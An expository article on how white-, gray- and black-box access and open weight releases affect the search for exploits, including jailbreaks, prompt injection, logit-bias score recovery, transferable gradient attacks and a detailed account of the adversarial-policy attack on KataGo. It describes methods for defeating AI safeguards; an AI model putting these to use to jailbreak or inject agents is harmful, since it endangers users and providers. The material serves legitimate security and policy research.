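# White-box, gray-box and black-box search for exploits in openly released AI agents

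## What an attacker can see, and what releasing an agent gives away

KataGo is a free, downloadable program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though that opponent loses to human amateurs. One question is how much the free download shortened their search. More generally, when a developer publishes an AI system, how much faster do people find ways to make it fail, and do those ways also work on systems that stay private?

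The developer of an open-weight system publishes its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A closed system stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders can reach it only through a website or an API, an interface that other software can call. The system under attack is called the victim, and one run of the victim on one input is a query.

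An exploit is an input or strategy that repeatedly makes the victim fail badly where it would normally do well. Against a Go program, it is a way of playing. Against an image classifier, it is usually an adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model misclassifies it. Two common exploits against language models are the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and the prompt injection, text planted in a web page or email that makes an agent follow the attacker instead of its user.

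### Three levels of access

With white-box access, the attacker can read the victim's weights, its activations (the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an output) and its gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most, and anyone who has the weights can compute it. With gray-box access, the attacker can run the victim on any input and read the scores it assigns to the possible outputs, but not its weights, activations or gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the final output.

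| | Go program | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, activations on any board position, gradients | Weights, activations, the effect of each pixel on each class score | Weights, activations, the effect of each piece of the prompt on the probability of an answer |
| Gray-box | A probability for every legal move | A probability for every class | A probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) |
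| Black-box | The move played | The label | The text |

Each level of access includes the ones below it. Whoever has the weights can also read the scores, so an attacker with more access can always use a method that needs less. But published attacks that use more access do not always perform better. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, adapted a strong score-reading attack to classifiers that return only their top label and its score. The adapted attack beat the previous best attack for that setting but mostly lost to one that uses only the label. When two papers report different speeds, the cause may be a better method rather than more access.

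Many real systems fall between these levels of access. Commercial image services often return scores for only a few top classes. Language-model APIs may show the probability of the most likely token and let the user add a fixed bonus, called a bias, to any other token's score. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to use these two features to recover a hidden score. The attacker searches for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token. That bias equals the gap between the token's log-probability and that of the most likely token. Each query halves the remaining search range, so finding a precise value takes few queries. A service that displays one score can therefore give gray-box access to a user willing to make the extra queries.

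Go programs such as KataGo raise a different difficulty because they normally search ahead through possible continuations before they move. The network's probabilities therefore predict the actual move only roughly. Wang and colleagues gave their adversary gray-box access, which let it evaluate KataGo's network on any position. They did not use the weights, although these were available to download. An attacker who runs a copy can also simulate the search, but the computation required grows with the depth of the victim's search.

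Access to a tool-using agent is even harder to classify, because the agent combines a language model with instructions, filters, stored documents and tools. If a company builds one on an open-weight model, an outsider may have white-box access to the model and black-box access to everything the company added.

### The same labels with other meanings

Definitions of these terms vary between papers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines black-box access as the ability to submit any image and receive the probability of every class, which is gray-box access as defined above. Most papers on image models do the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which studies attacks on language-model defences, divides black-box access into "with logits" (logits are raw output scores) and "generation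 only".

The meaning of "gray-box" varies even more. The US standards institute NIST (2025) applies it to an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and also to one who has the weights but not the training data. The second attacker can compute gradients, and most machine-learning papers would call the attack white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for access that can include some internal activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for a company that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, prompts and records of tool calls.

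Papers also classify fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies it as "outside-the-box" access, together with source code and documentation. Anyone comparing two "black-box" results has to check what each query returned before drawing a conclusion about access.

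### What a release gives besides gradients

An attacker who downloads an agent can query it without being charged per query or logged by the provider. Every query to a closed service passes through the provider's computers, may cost money and can leave a record. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that an attack of a million queries on one commercial image filter would cost $2,400, at $2.40 per thousand predictions. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that attacks of this type send thousands of inputs, nearly all slight variations on one picture, and that a provider can watch for this pattern.

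Live agents add further obstacles. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a test in which people emailed an agent to make it leak a secret. Their 6,000 attempts cost $500 in tokens, and the volume of mail got a Google account suspended, but nobody got the secret. An attacker searching a private copy of the same agent would not have been interrupted, though the copy might have resisted just as well.

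A downloaded agent also stays the same while an attacker works on it, whereas a closed provider can change its own at any time. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that combined token biases with reported probabilities. After the researchers told OpenAI about it, the company stopped biases from affecting those probabilities, and the researchers had to develop costlier versions that didn't use the probabilities. A provider can also withdraw a closed model entirely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, where OpenAI reverted an update in April 2025 after outside testers found the updated model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI can't do this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than 3 million times a month.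 It can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep their weaknesses for as long as people run them.

Some developers release more than the final weights. KataGo's developers also published its training code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. Wang and colleagues built their attack on the training code and used the checkpoints as progressively stronger opponents. Their adversary started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against the finished program, so it played weak early checkpoints first and moved to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

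Finally, anyone with a copy of an agent can alter it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that access to the weights often makes it easy to reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that developers who release the weights permanently lose the power to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. An altered copy can also help an attacker study the original. Wang and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a copy of KataGo's network until it predicts how KataGo replies to the adversary, which would take much less computation than simulating KataGo's full search. This method needs KataGo's weights as a starting point, even though the attacker never computes a gradient with respect to the board.

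"Weight access" thus combines several advantages, and few experiments separate them. The KataGo attack relied on unlimited queries, a fixed victim, old checkpoints and published code, so it is good evidence that an open release can help an attacker, but not evidence about gradients. Comparing a gradient attack on a downloaded model with an attack on a paid API doesn't isolate the effect of gradients either, because the price of a query, the risk of detection and the stability of the target also differ. A fair test of gradients would keep the victim and the budget constant and change only what the attacker can read.

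Suya and colleagues describe a situation that comes close to testing how much hiding the weights protects a model. The victim model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that keeps the weights encrypted. The attacker can query the model without limit but can't see its weights. The worse attackers did against this sealed copy than against an open one, the more protection hiding the weights would provide, even with unlimited queries. If they did nearly as well, hiding the weights would protect little, and limits on querying would deserve more of a defender's attention.

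### Whom an exploit harms

Someone who wants to misuse a model on their own computer seldom needs an exploit, because they can modify the model instead. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* observes that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals of open-weight models and that users can switch off any separate monitoring. A new jailbreak adds little to what someone with their own copy could already do.

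An attacker has less control over an agent that someone else runs. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, points out that cloud companies also host open-weight models for customers. A firm might build an email assistant or a help desk on such a model. An outsider can only send inputs to the firm's copy, not edit it. But they can download an identical copy and practise on it as often as necessary before sending the firm's copy any input.

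Who is harmed depends on the attack. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's intentions, and Nasr and colleagues note that the usual concern is content harmful to the public. In a prompt injection, the attacker works against the user, whose agent may leak private data, delete files or send emails without permission. When someone exploits a Go bot, its operator loses some games.

An exploit developed against an open system may also work against closed ones. Researchers call this transfer, and they call the accessible model an attacker uses to develop the exploit a surrogate. An open release can therefore expose people who never used the released model, though if the exploit doesn't transfer, the damage is limited to those who deploy that model or its close relatives.

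### Measuring the cost of a search

To say that access speeds up a search, researchers need a way to measure the effort a search takes. Four common measures are queries to the victim, training steps of the attack, computation and hours of human work. Counting queries suits closed services, where each query costs money and may attract attention. A single query to a downloaded model costs almost nothing, so total computation is a better guide. Researchers often give it in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

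Counting training steps can be misleading because the computation per step varies so much. GCG, a gradient-guided attack on language models, takes 500 steps to tune a suffix of 20 tokens, and Nasr and colleagues note that each step runs the victim 512 times, for a total of 256,000 queries. A single attack can also look much smaller by one measure than by another. Wang and colleagues' strongest adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but used 14% as much computation, because its later games were against versions of KataGo that searched far ahead before each move. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time, having found that some attacks with quick steps do better when every method gets the same number of minutes instead of the same number of steps.

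The same outcome can take very different amounts of human effort. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in each of two AI systems released six months apart. The earlier system took an expert 10 minutes with an already public method, while the later one took more than 7 hours and a new method.

The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the victim fail in the way the attacker intended. It means little unless the attacker's budget is reported too. Ilyas and colleagues' attacks on an image classifier succeeded 99.2% of the time with class scores and 90% of the time with only the top label, but the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 2.7 million.

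An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries at the final target. VentureBeat reported from the documentation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that, when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) estimates that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts.

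For game agents, a compute budget also helps distinguish an exploit from stronger play. Anyone with enough computing power could beat KataGo by training a better Go program, but that wouldn't be an exploit. Wang and colleagues tracked the compute used to train their adversary partly to rule this out, and they also checked that the adversary loses to players whom KataGo beats easily.

Some studies deliberately give attackers a large compute budget. Nasr and colleagues do this because they want to know whether a defence can fail at all, not how much work it takes to break it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tried. This is strong evidence that those defences do not hold, but it is not a measure of how much time an attacker saves by having the weights.

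## Four views on whether open weights help attackers

Researchers broadly agree that anyone can alter a downloaded model and that its developer can't take it back. They disagree about how releasing a model's weights affects the search for exploits. Some think it endangers the users of every similar system, including closed ones. Others think access to a model's internals mainly helps the people who fix it, as long as attackers don't have that access too. Advocates of open release reply that defenders do best when everyone can inspect the model. Some security researchers think the weights make little difference, because skilled and patient attackers succeed without them.

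### Open weights expose everyone

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that for some very capable ones the risks of publishing the weights may outweigh the benefits. Much of their case is about people who modify their own copy. The part about exploits in unmodified models fits together with two experimental papers from the same year, and the combined argument runs as follows:

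1. The search is the costly part of an attack. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, point out that jailbreaks used to depend on people inventing scenarios that led a model astray, and that attempts to automate this work had had little success.
2. Weights make the search cheaper. An attacker with gradients can shortlist the changes to a prompt that look most likely to help, where an attacker without them has to guess. A program can then do what used to take human ingenuity.
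3. Different systems share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues developed their prompts on small open models and found that they also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. Wang and colleagues drew a similar lesson from Go: someone could learn an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one.
4. A release therefore lowers the cost of attacking systems whose owners published nothing. In the words of Seger and colleagues, "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others".
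5. Defenders can't cancel this out with patches, because repairs to AI models are slow and incomplete, and many users never install them.

The claim that a release exposes everyone assumes both that weights speed up the search for exploits and that those exploits carry over to other models. If the exploits don't carry over, a release harms only the people who deploy the released model. If weights don't speed up the search, attackers lose little when developers keep the weights private.

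Seger and colleagues give several reasons for the last premise. When engineers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can usually write a patch that removes it completely and distribute it automatically. Nobody understands the internals of a large model well enough to do the same. A model also can't reliably distinguish a prompt injection from the surrounding text, so there may be no single fault to correct. A software patch protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes a behaviour, and users who want that behaviour have a reason to keep the old version. This incentive problem applies more to jailbreaks than to prompt injections, which give the firm running the model a strong reason to update.

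The evidence that open and closed systems share weaknesses is weaker than the confident wording suggests. Wang and colleagues presented transfer from open to closed systems as one possible implication of their results. Zou and colleagues suggested that their prompts may have worked better on OpenAI's models than on others because Vicuna, one of the open models they used, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna inherited its weakness from a particular closed model, and an unrelated model might not share it.

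Attackers can also get unlimited queries without an open release. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker gets gray-box access by running any copy of a Go program, including one bought in a shop.

Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance between attack and defence will vary with the model, its use and the parts that its developer releases. They also accept that, for most AI, open release had done more good than harm up to 2023. People who worry about exposure needn't oppose openness in general. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger now says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that open models without dangerous capabilities are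 a public good and that the company has never asked for a ban. *Media Monitor* also reports Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. This concern differs from exposure because it is about people misusing a capable model, and it would hold even if nobody ever found an exploit in the model.

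### Defenders should see more than attackers

Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its flaws before someone hostile does. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained adversaries that could watch the internal activations of a game-playing agent while they played against it. They argue that such methods give defenders an advantage:

1. An adversary that can read an agent's internals finds the agent's flaws faster than one that sees only its behaviour.
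2. Developers can always read the internals of their own agent. Attackers generally can't.
3. Attackers also get fewer attempts, because a developer who controls access through an API can limit them or charge for them.
4. Better white-box methods therefore do more for the people debugging an agent than for the people attacking it.

This argument and the case that open weights expose everyone both start from the premise that reading the weights speeds up the search for exploits. They differ over who reads the weights, and a release changes who can. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could plausibly have white-box access if the designers make the agent open-source. They give the example of Tesla, which they say had to publish its Autopilot driving system in 2019 because of the licences on some components. By their account, a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent could then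 easily search it for weaknesses.

Once the weights are published, the second premise no longer holds. Neither does the third, because nobody limits queries to a downloaded copy. The developer can still search as fast as before, but everyone else can now search just as fast.

A developer has a head start over attackers. Before release, nobody else has the weights, so the developer can look for exploits and retrain the model to resist them. After release, it may still have unpublished material, such as the training data. But before release the developer can use only the search methods that exist at the time. If someone invents a better one a year later, they can run it on the published copy, which the developer can't change.

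When the weights stay private, only the people the developer lets in have this advantage, and a small or careless team may never use it. This is one reason some supporters of private weights also want selected outside evaluators to have deep access.

### Openness lets many defenders look

The belief that publicity improves security is older than computers. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them says that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret, and a key is short and easy to change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the rule as "the enemy knows the system". The rule is practical because many people have to handle a cipher machine, so its design will leak sooner or later, and replacing every machine is slow.

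Most civilian cryptography now uses published algorithms, and open-source programmers make a related case for publishing code: people who can read it can find and fix its faults. Supporters of open weights extend the case to AI:

1. Secrecy gives weak protection, because secrets leak. Meta at first restricted its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights were on the public internet about a week later, as Seger and colleagues recount.
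2. A large and varied group of outsiders finds flaws that a developer's own staff miss.
3. Some of this work needs the weights. Researchers can't study how a model represents a harmful request, for instance, if they can see only its answers.
4. What outsiders learn from one model helps the developers of others, who can avoid the same weakness.
5. Attackers already have closed models, search engines and earlier open releases. Only the risk that a new release adds to these should count against it.

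The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, set out much of this case in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). "Dual-use" means useful for both civilian and harmful purposes. The agency found that open models let more people test a model under more conditions, look for vulnerabilities and write patches. But it also warned that experiments on published weights can reveal new routes of attack. It concluded that the evidence in 2024 was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

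#### The test of marginal risk

The last premise in the list requires separating the risk that a release adds from the risk that exists anyway. NTIA calls the added risk marginal risk and sets three conditions for it. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to count as dual-use foundation models. Finally, it must come from *future* releases, beyond the risk from models that people can already download.

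A jailbreak for a newly released model adds to the marginal risk only if it meets three conditions. First, attackers couldn't have found an equally useful jailbreak for a closed model just as easily. Second, the answer it produces must be more dangerous than what a search engine or a small model would supply. Third, it must give attackers something that existing open models do not.

The third condition matters most for attacks that move from open to closed systems. Attackers already have many open models on which to develop these attacks, so another adds little unless it resembles the closed targets more closely than the existing ones do. But many releases could each add a little and together add a lot, and comparing each release only with the one before would miss the total. To prevent one misuse of its test, NTIA says that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute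 another.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turn the idea into a six-step procedure. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and then the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked had left this analysis incomplete. They conclude that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

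The procedure gives different results for different threats. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk through automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could run the same searches. They judged the added risk from fake intimate images to be considerable. The first judgement held only if defenders kept better access to the best tools than attackers had, so this part of the case for openness uses the idea of a defender's advantage.

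The authors also say that the procedure doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't be used to decide whether to release a model, and that it covers only threats somebody has already thought of. It therefore misses new kinds of exploit. According to NTIA, researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back may appear only after its release.

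#### Does the comparison with ciphers hold?

Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy has the system, but he did not tell them to hand it over. Applied to AI, his rule supports testing every model as though attackers had the weights, which a developer can do while keeping them private. Nasr and colleagues use the rule this way, citing Kerckhoffs when they assume an attacker who knows the design of a defence and has plenty of computing power.

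A model also has no good equivalent of a cipher's key. A published cipher stays safe because finding the key would take more computation than any attacker has. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no secret remains, and nobody has shown that finding an exploit takes more computation than an ordinary attacker has. Weights also make a poor key for a closed system, because they are large, they take months and a lot of money to replace, and one leak exposes them permanently. The rule is therefore a reason not to rely on hidden weights for safety, but it does not imply that a model with published weights will be safe.

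The KataGo case illustrates a problem with the claim that many people will find the flaws. Thousands of people, including many enthusiasts and professionals, used the program after it became public in 2019, but ordinary use didn't amount to a search for flaws. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weaknesses they describe until they trained an adversary to look for them. The open release did make it easy for an outside team to carry out such a search, and KataGo's developers changed their training in response.

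Seger and colleagues accept that open release lets many more skilled people examine a model, and they think this helps most with complicated safety problems that nobody yet understands. Their objection is that after someone finds a flaw, a fix still has to exist and reach the people running the model.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that openness may reduce shared weaknesses. When many products depend on one closed model, a single flaw can affect all of them, much as the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws affected a large share of the world's computers. Open models are easier to customise, so products built on them may differ more in behaviour and fail together less often. This requires developers to make substantial changes, because firms that run the same downloaded model unaltered share the same flaws, which an attacker can study at leisure.

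#### What supporters of openness say now

Recent statements are more cautious about the most capable models. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports an October announcement by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot said that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. It also said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the new model's training because it doesn't want to release weights that push the limits of AI hacking.

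Simon Hedlin argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, because most capable open models are now Chinese. He cites an AISI estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability. NTIA had recommended tracking this gap. A short gap makes it easier to argue that a given release adds little, but it also gives defenders less time to prepare for abilities that will soon be available without monitoring.

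Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether recent events had made his position outdated. He says the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026. He also thinks the strain on emergency security teams looks like a sign that the system is working, with more people and money going into repairs.

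These statements are mostly about using AI to find flaws in other software. They show that a widely available tool can help both attackers and defenders, but they don't show whether publishing a model's weights makes that model itself easier to repair.

### Effort matters more than weights

Nasr and colleagues compare attacks on AI with the rest of computer security, where people have long broken into systems whose insides they could not see. Their paper supplies most of the case for thinking that weights are a minor factor:

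1. In ordinary computer security, human ingenuity produces most of the best new attacks. Programs do better only when the task is a simple search, such as guessing passwords.
2. Image classifiers turned out to be an exception, because cheap gradient methods broke their defences far more reliably than any person could. Language models don't follow that pattern. An attacker has to replace whole tokens, and a small change of wording can shift the model's behaviour in ways that a gradient doesn't predict.
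3. The methods that work best on language models operate directly on text. An attacker can train a second model to propose prompts, breed successful prompts together through many rounds of variation, or rely on skilled people. None of these methods needs the victim's gradients.
4. A closed system still has to answer its users, so attackers can apply such methods to it.
5. Hiding the weights therefore leaves the main route of attack open.

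Supporters of the other views partly agree. NTIA notes that people already bypass the safeguards of closed models with prompts they find online or by fine-tuning the models through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without checking how well its safeguards work.

Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr helped introduce the gradient attack with Zou and colleagues in 2023, in the paper that people now cite for the danger of open weights. Two years later they led a paper that describes gradient attacks on text as unreliable and recommends other methods. The two positions are compatible, because a gradient attack can break several models and still be a poor general tool, especially against a defence its inventors never considered.

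The KataGo case fits the first premise badly, because a training program found a strategy that years of human play had not uncovered. But a human expert could then learn the strategy from the game records and use it without a computer.

The argument's weak point is that it treats effort and access as alternatives, but a skilled person with a private copy can work longer, more cheaply and without anyone watching. NTIA notes that the provider of a closed model can screen customers' fine-tuning data and add safety examples to it, but that such measures don't reliably work once the weights are public. Knowing that closed systems also break isn't enough to work out how often they break or how much it costs to break them.

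Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence offers no real security if a few days of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. This is a sensible standard for judging whether a defence is sound, but a company that runs a service also cares how long an attack takes, because days of visible queries give it time to notice the attack and close the account.

### Three questions that divide the views

Many people hold more than one of these positions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) lists as coauthors Elizabeth Seger; Rishi Bommasani, who worked on marginal risk; and Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team that attacked KataGo. In it, they accept that open weights permit more research and testing, that open models give attackers more ways in, and that jailbreaks work on both open and closed models. The remaining dispute is mostly about how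 large these effects are, which experiments can address.

The exposure argument and the idea of a defender's advantage would both gain support if attackers who can read the weights found exploits much sooner than attackers who see only scores or final outputs, given the same victim and budget. A small difference in speed would favour the view that effort matters more than access. It would also weaken part of the case for openness, because outsiders could test a closed model almost as well through an API.

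Open weights may help attackers more against some kinds of system than others. Gradients, for example, could help a lot against image classifiers but only slightly against chatbots. If so, people who generalise from one kind of system will keep disagreeing with people who study another.

**Do attacks carry over to closed systems?** The exposure argument would gain support if exploits often worked on closed systems that the attacker never queried while developing them, and lose support if they worked only on the released model and its close relatives. Frequent transfer would also undermine the defender's advantage for developers who keep their own weights private, since attackers could practise on a competitor's release.

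A transferred exploit counts against the effort view only if it takes less effort than attacking the closed system directly. A study that reports only how often exploits transfer leaves out this comparison. Transfer can also help defenders, because the owners of closed models may learn of a flaw from its discovery in an open one. Zou and colleagues gave OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic their preliminary results before publishing.

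**Who gains from a discovery?** Attackers and defenders can both use a fast search and a transferable exploit, so the first two answers don't settle who gains. Seger and colleagues use a list of factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. The factors are whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether each can use it, how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

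The case for openness is stronger if outsiders report flaws, the repairs also stop redesigned attacks, and most users install them. Repairs that stop only the original exploit, or that never reach the copies in use, would favour the exposure argument. If developers' own white-box searches find most of the serious flaws before anyone outside does, then defenders have a real advantage that they lose by releasing the weights. If attackers keep finding the same exploits independently through ordinary queries, then releasing the weights changed little. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know when a defender first found each flaw, when a working repair reached users, and when an attacker first exploited the flaw.

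## How much access speeds the search: game agents

Games make it easy to measure how much work an exploit takes. Every game has a result, an attacker who can run the victim can play a million games against it, and the attacker's effort can be compared with the computation used to train the victim. The best-known case, the attack on KataGo, shows what an attacker can do with each part of a release, but it doesn't compare levels of access. A smaller experiment in simulated football does compare them.

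### How the attack on KataGo works

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses these outputs to explore continuations, adding positions to a tree one at a time. Each addition counts as a visit. With one visit per move, KataGo doesn't look ahead, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional. They estimate that it is better than any human beyond about 128 visits per move.

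Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new network, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They used only the positions where the adversary was to move, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also searches before it moves, and for that it has to predict KataGo's replies. A program that plays against itself can use its own network to predict both sides. An adversary that did this would prepare for an opponent who plays like the adversary. The researchers therefore changed the search to take KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, and called the result Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. Each visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree:

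- Where the adversary is to move, at position x, the search follows the move whose resulting position c has the highest value of V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)). V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions already examined after that move. P(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives the move. S counts the positions examined from a given point onward, leaving out unfinished ones where KataGo is to move, and α is a constant. The V term favours moves that have looked good so far, while the other term favours plausible moves that the search has seldom tried.
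- Where KataGo is to move, the search draws a reply at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's network.

When the search reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and updates the averages. After 600 visits, the adversary usually plays the move it has explored most.

This is the sampling variant, A-MCTS-S. It predicts KataGo's moves perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, runs KataGo's whole search at every point in the tree where KataGo is to move. This is more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, which makes it too slow to be practical against a victim with 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues trained both of their main adversaries with the sampling variant.

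A partial simulation can still help. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the strongest adversary lost nine, and the team's Go expert found that it had thrown away a winning position in five of those losses. The researchers gave those five positions to the recursive variant, which found the right move in all of them but needed between 10 and 100,000 simulated visits to do so.

Each adversary's network needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position that KataGo's network needs. Each trained against a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. One adversary faced six of KataGo's published checkpoints, the earliest from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and moved on each time it won more than half its games. The other started with a much earlier checkpoint and faced eleven checkpoints playing without search. It then faced the final network with search,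 with the number of visits doubling from 2 to 131,072, and had to win three games in four before each increase.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass. Under the computer rules KataGo trained on, the game ends when both players pass in succession, and the board is scored as it stands. Human players would first agree which stones are dead and remove them. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for that area because the stray stones were still there. In a sample of 250 games against KataGo without search, this happened 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated that it had a more than 99.5% chance of winning and would win by about 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86 points after the adversary's next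 move.

Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early, as humans do, so those settings did not cause its early passes, although some people suspected they had.

Training this pass adversary took 20.4 GPU-days on Nvidia V100 processors, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo's final network. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with the sampling variant and 88% with the recursive one. At 32 visits or more, it couldn't exploit KataGo.

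Finding a weakness of this sort did not require a trained adversary. After watching the pass adversary, the researchers wrote a few simple scripts, including one that plays random legal moves near the edge of the board. Playing White, this script won 45% of its games against the final network without search. An older checkpoint, also without search, lost every game to this script and to another that played random moves anywhere on the board. Black-box access would have been enough to find either weakness.

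The second exploit was harder to find. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, then repeated the attack. The new adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network often estimates KataGo's chance of winning at 99% until a move or so before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs of this kind misjudge groups that loop back on themselves, which are very rare in ordinary games.

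This cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training computation. Its results against KataGo without the extra rule were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the attacker's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from the high 50s to the low 80s in percent. But KataGo takes more than an hour per move at that setting on an expensive home computer, so even the low end would mean that extra search is no practical protection.

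The 14% figure overstates the computation needed to beat KataGo at normal settings. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's training computation, the adversary was winning 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the version with the no-early-passing rule. After 1,206 GPU-days it was winning 94%, and the remaining thousand GPU-days raised that only to 95.7%. However, these totals cover only the training of the successful adversaries and leave out the time people spent on the project, which began after a team member had constructed a board position that confused KataGo.

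### Checking that the adversary can't really play Go

Wang and colleagues wanted to show that the adversary was exploiting KataGo, not outplaying it. They looked for a circle of results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. Such a circle could not exist if playing strength alone decided the games.

A Go novice on the research team played both adversaries and beat them, the pass adversary overwhelmingly and the cyclic one by smaller margins. The team then put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and got a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu.

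The test was flawed because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, so it planned for replies they often didn't make. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have changed much, because the adversaries also did poorly against some other checkpoints of KataGo, which shouldn't happen to a program that plays sound Go.

### What the attackers used

Wang and colleagues used only gray-box access, although the weights were public. The published checkpoints and training code still helped them. The code also trains a network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board at the end of the game, so the adversary learned something even from its early defeats.

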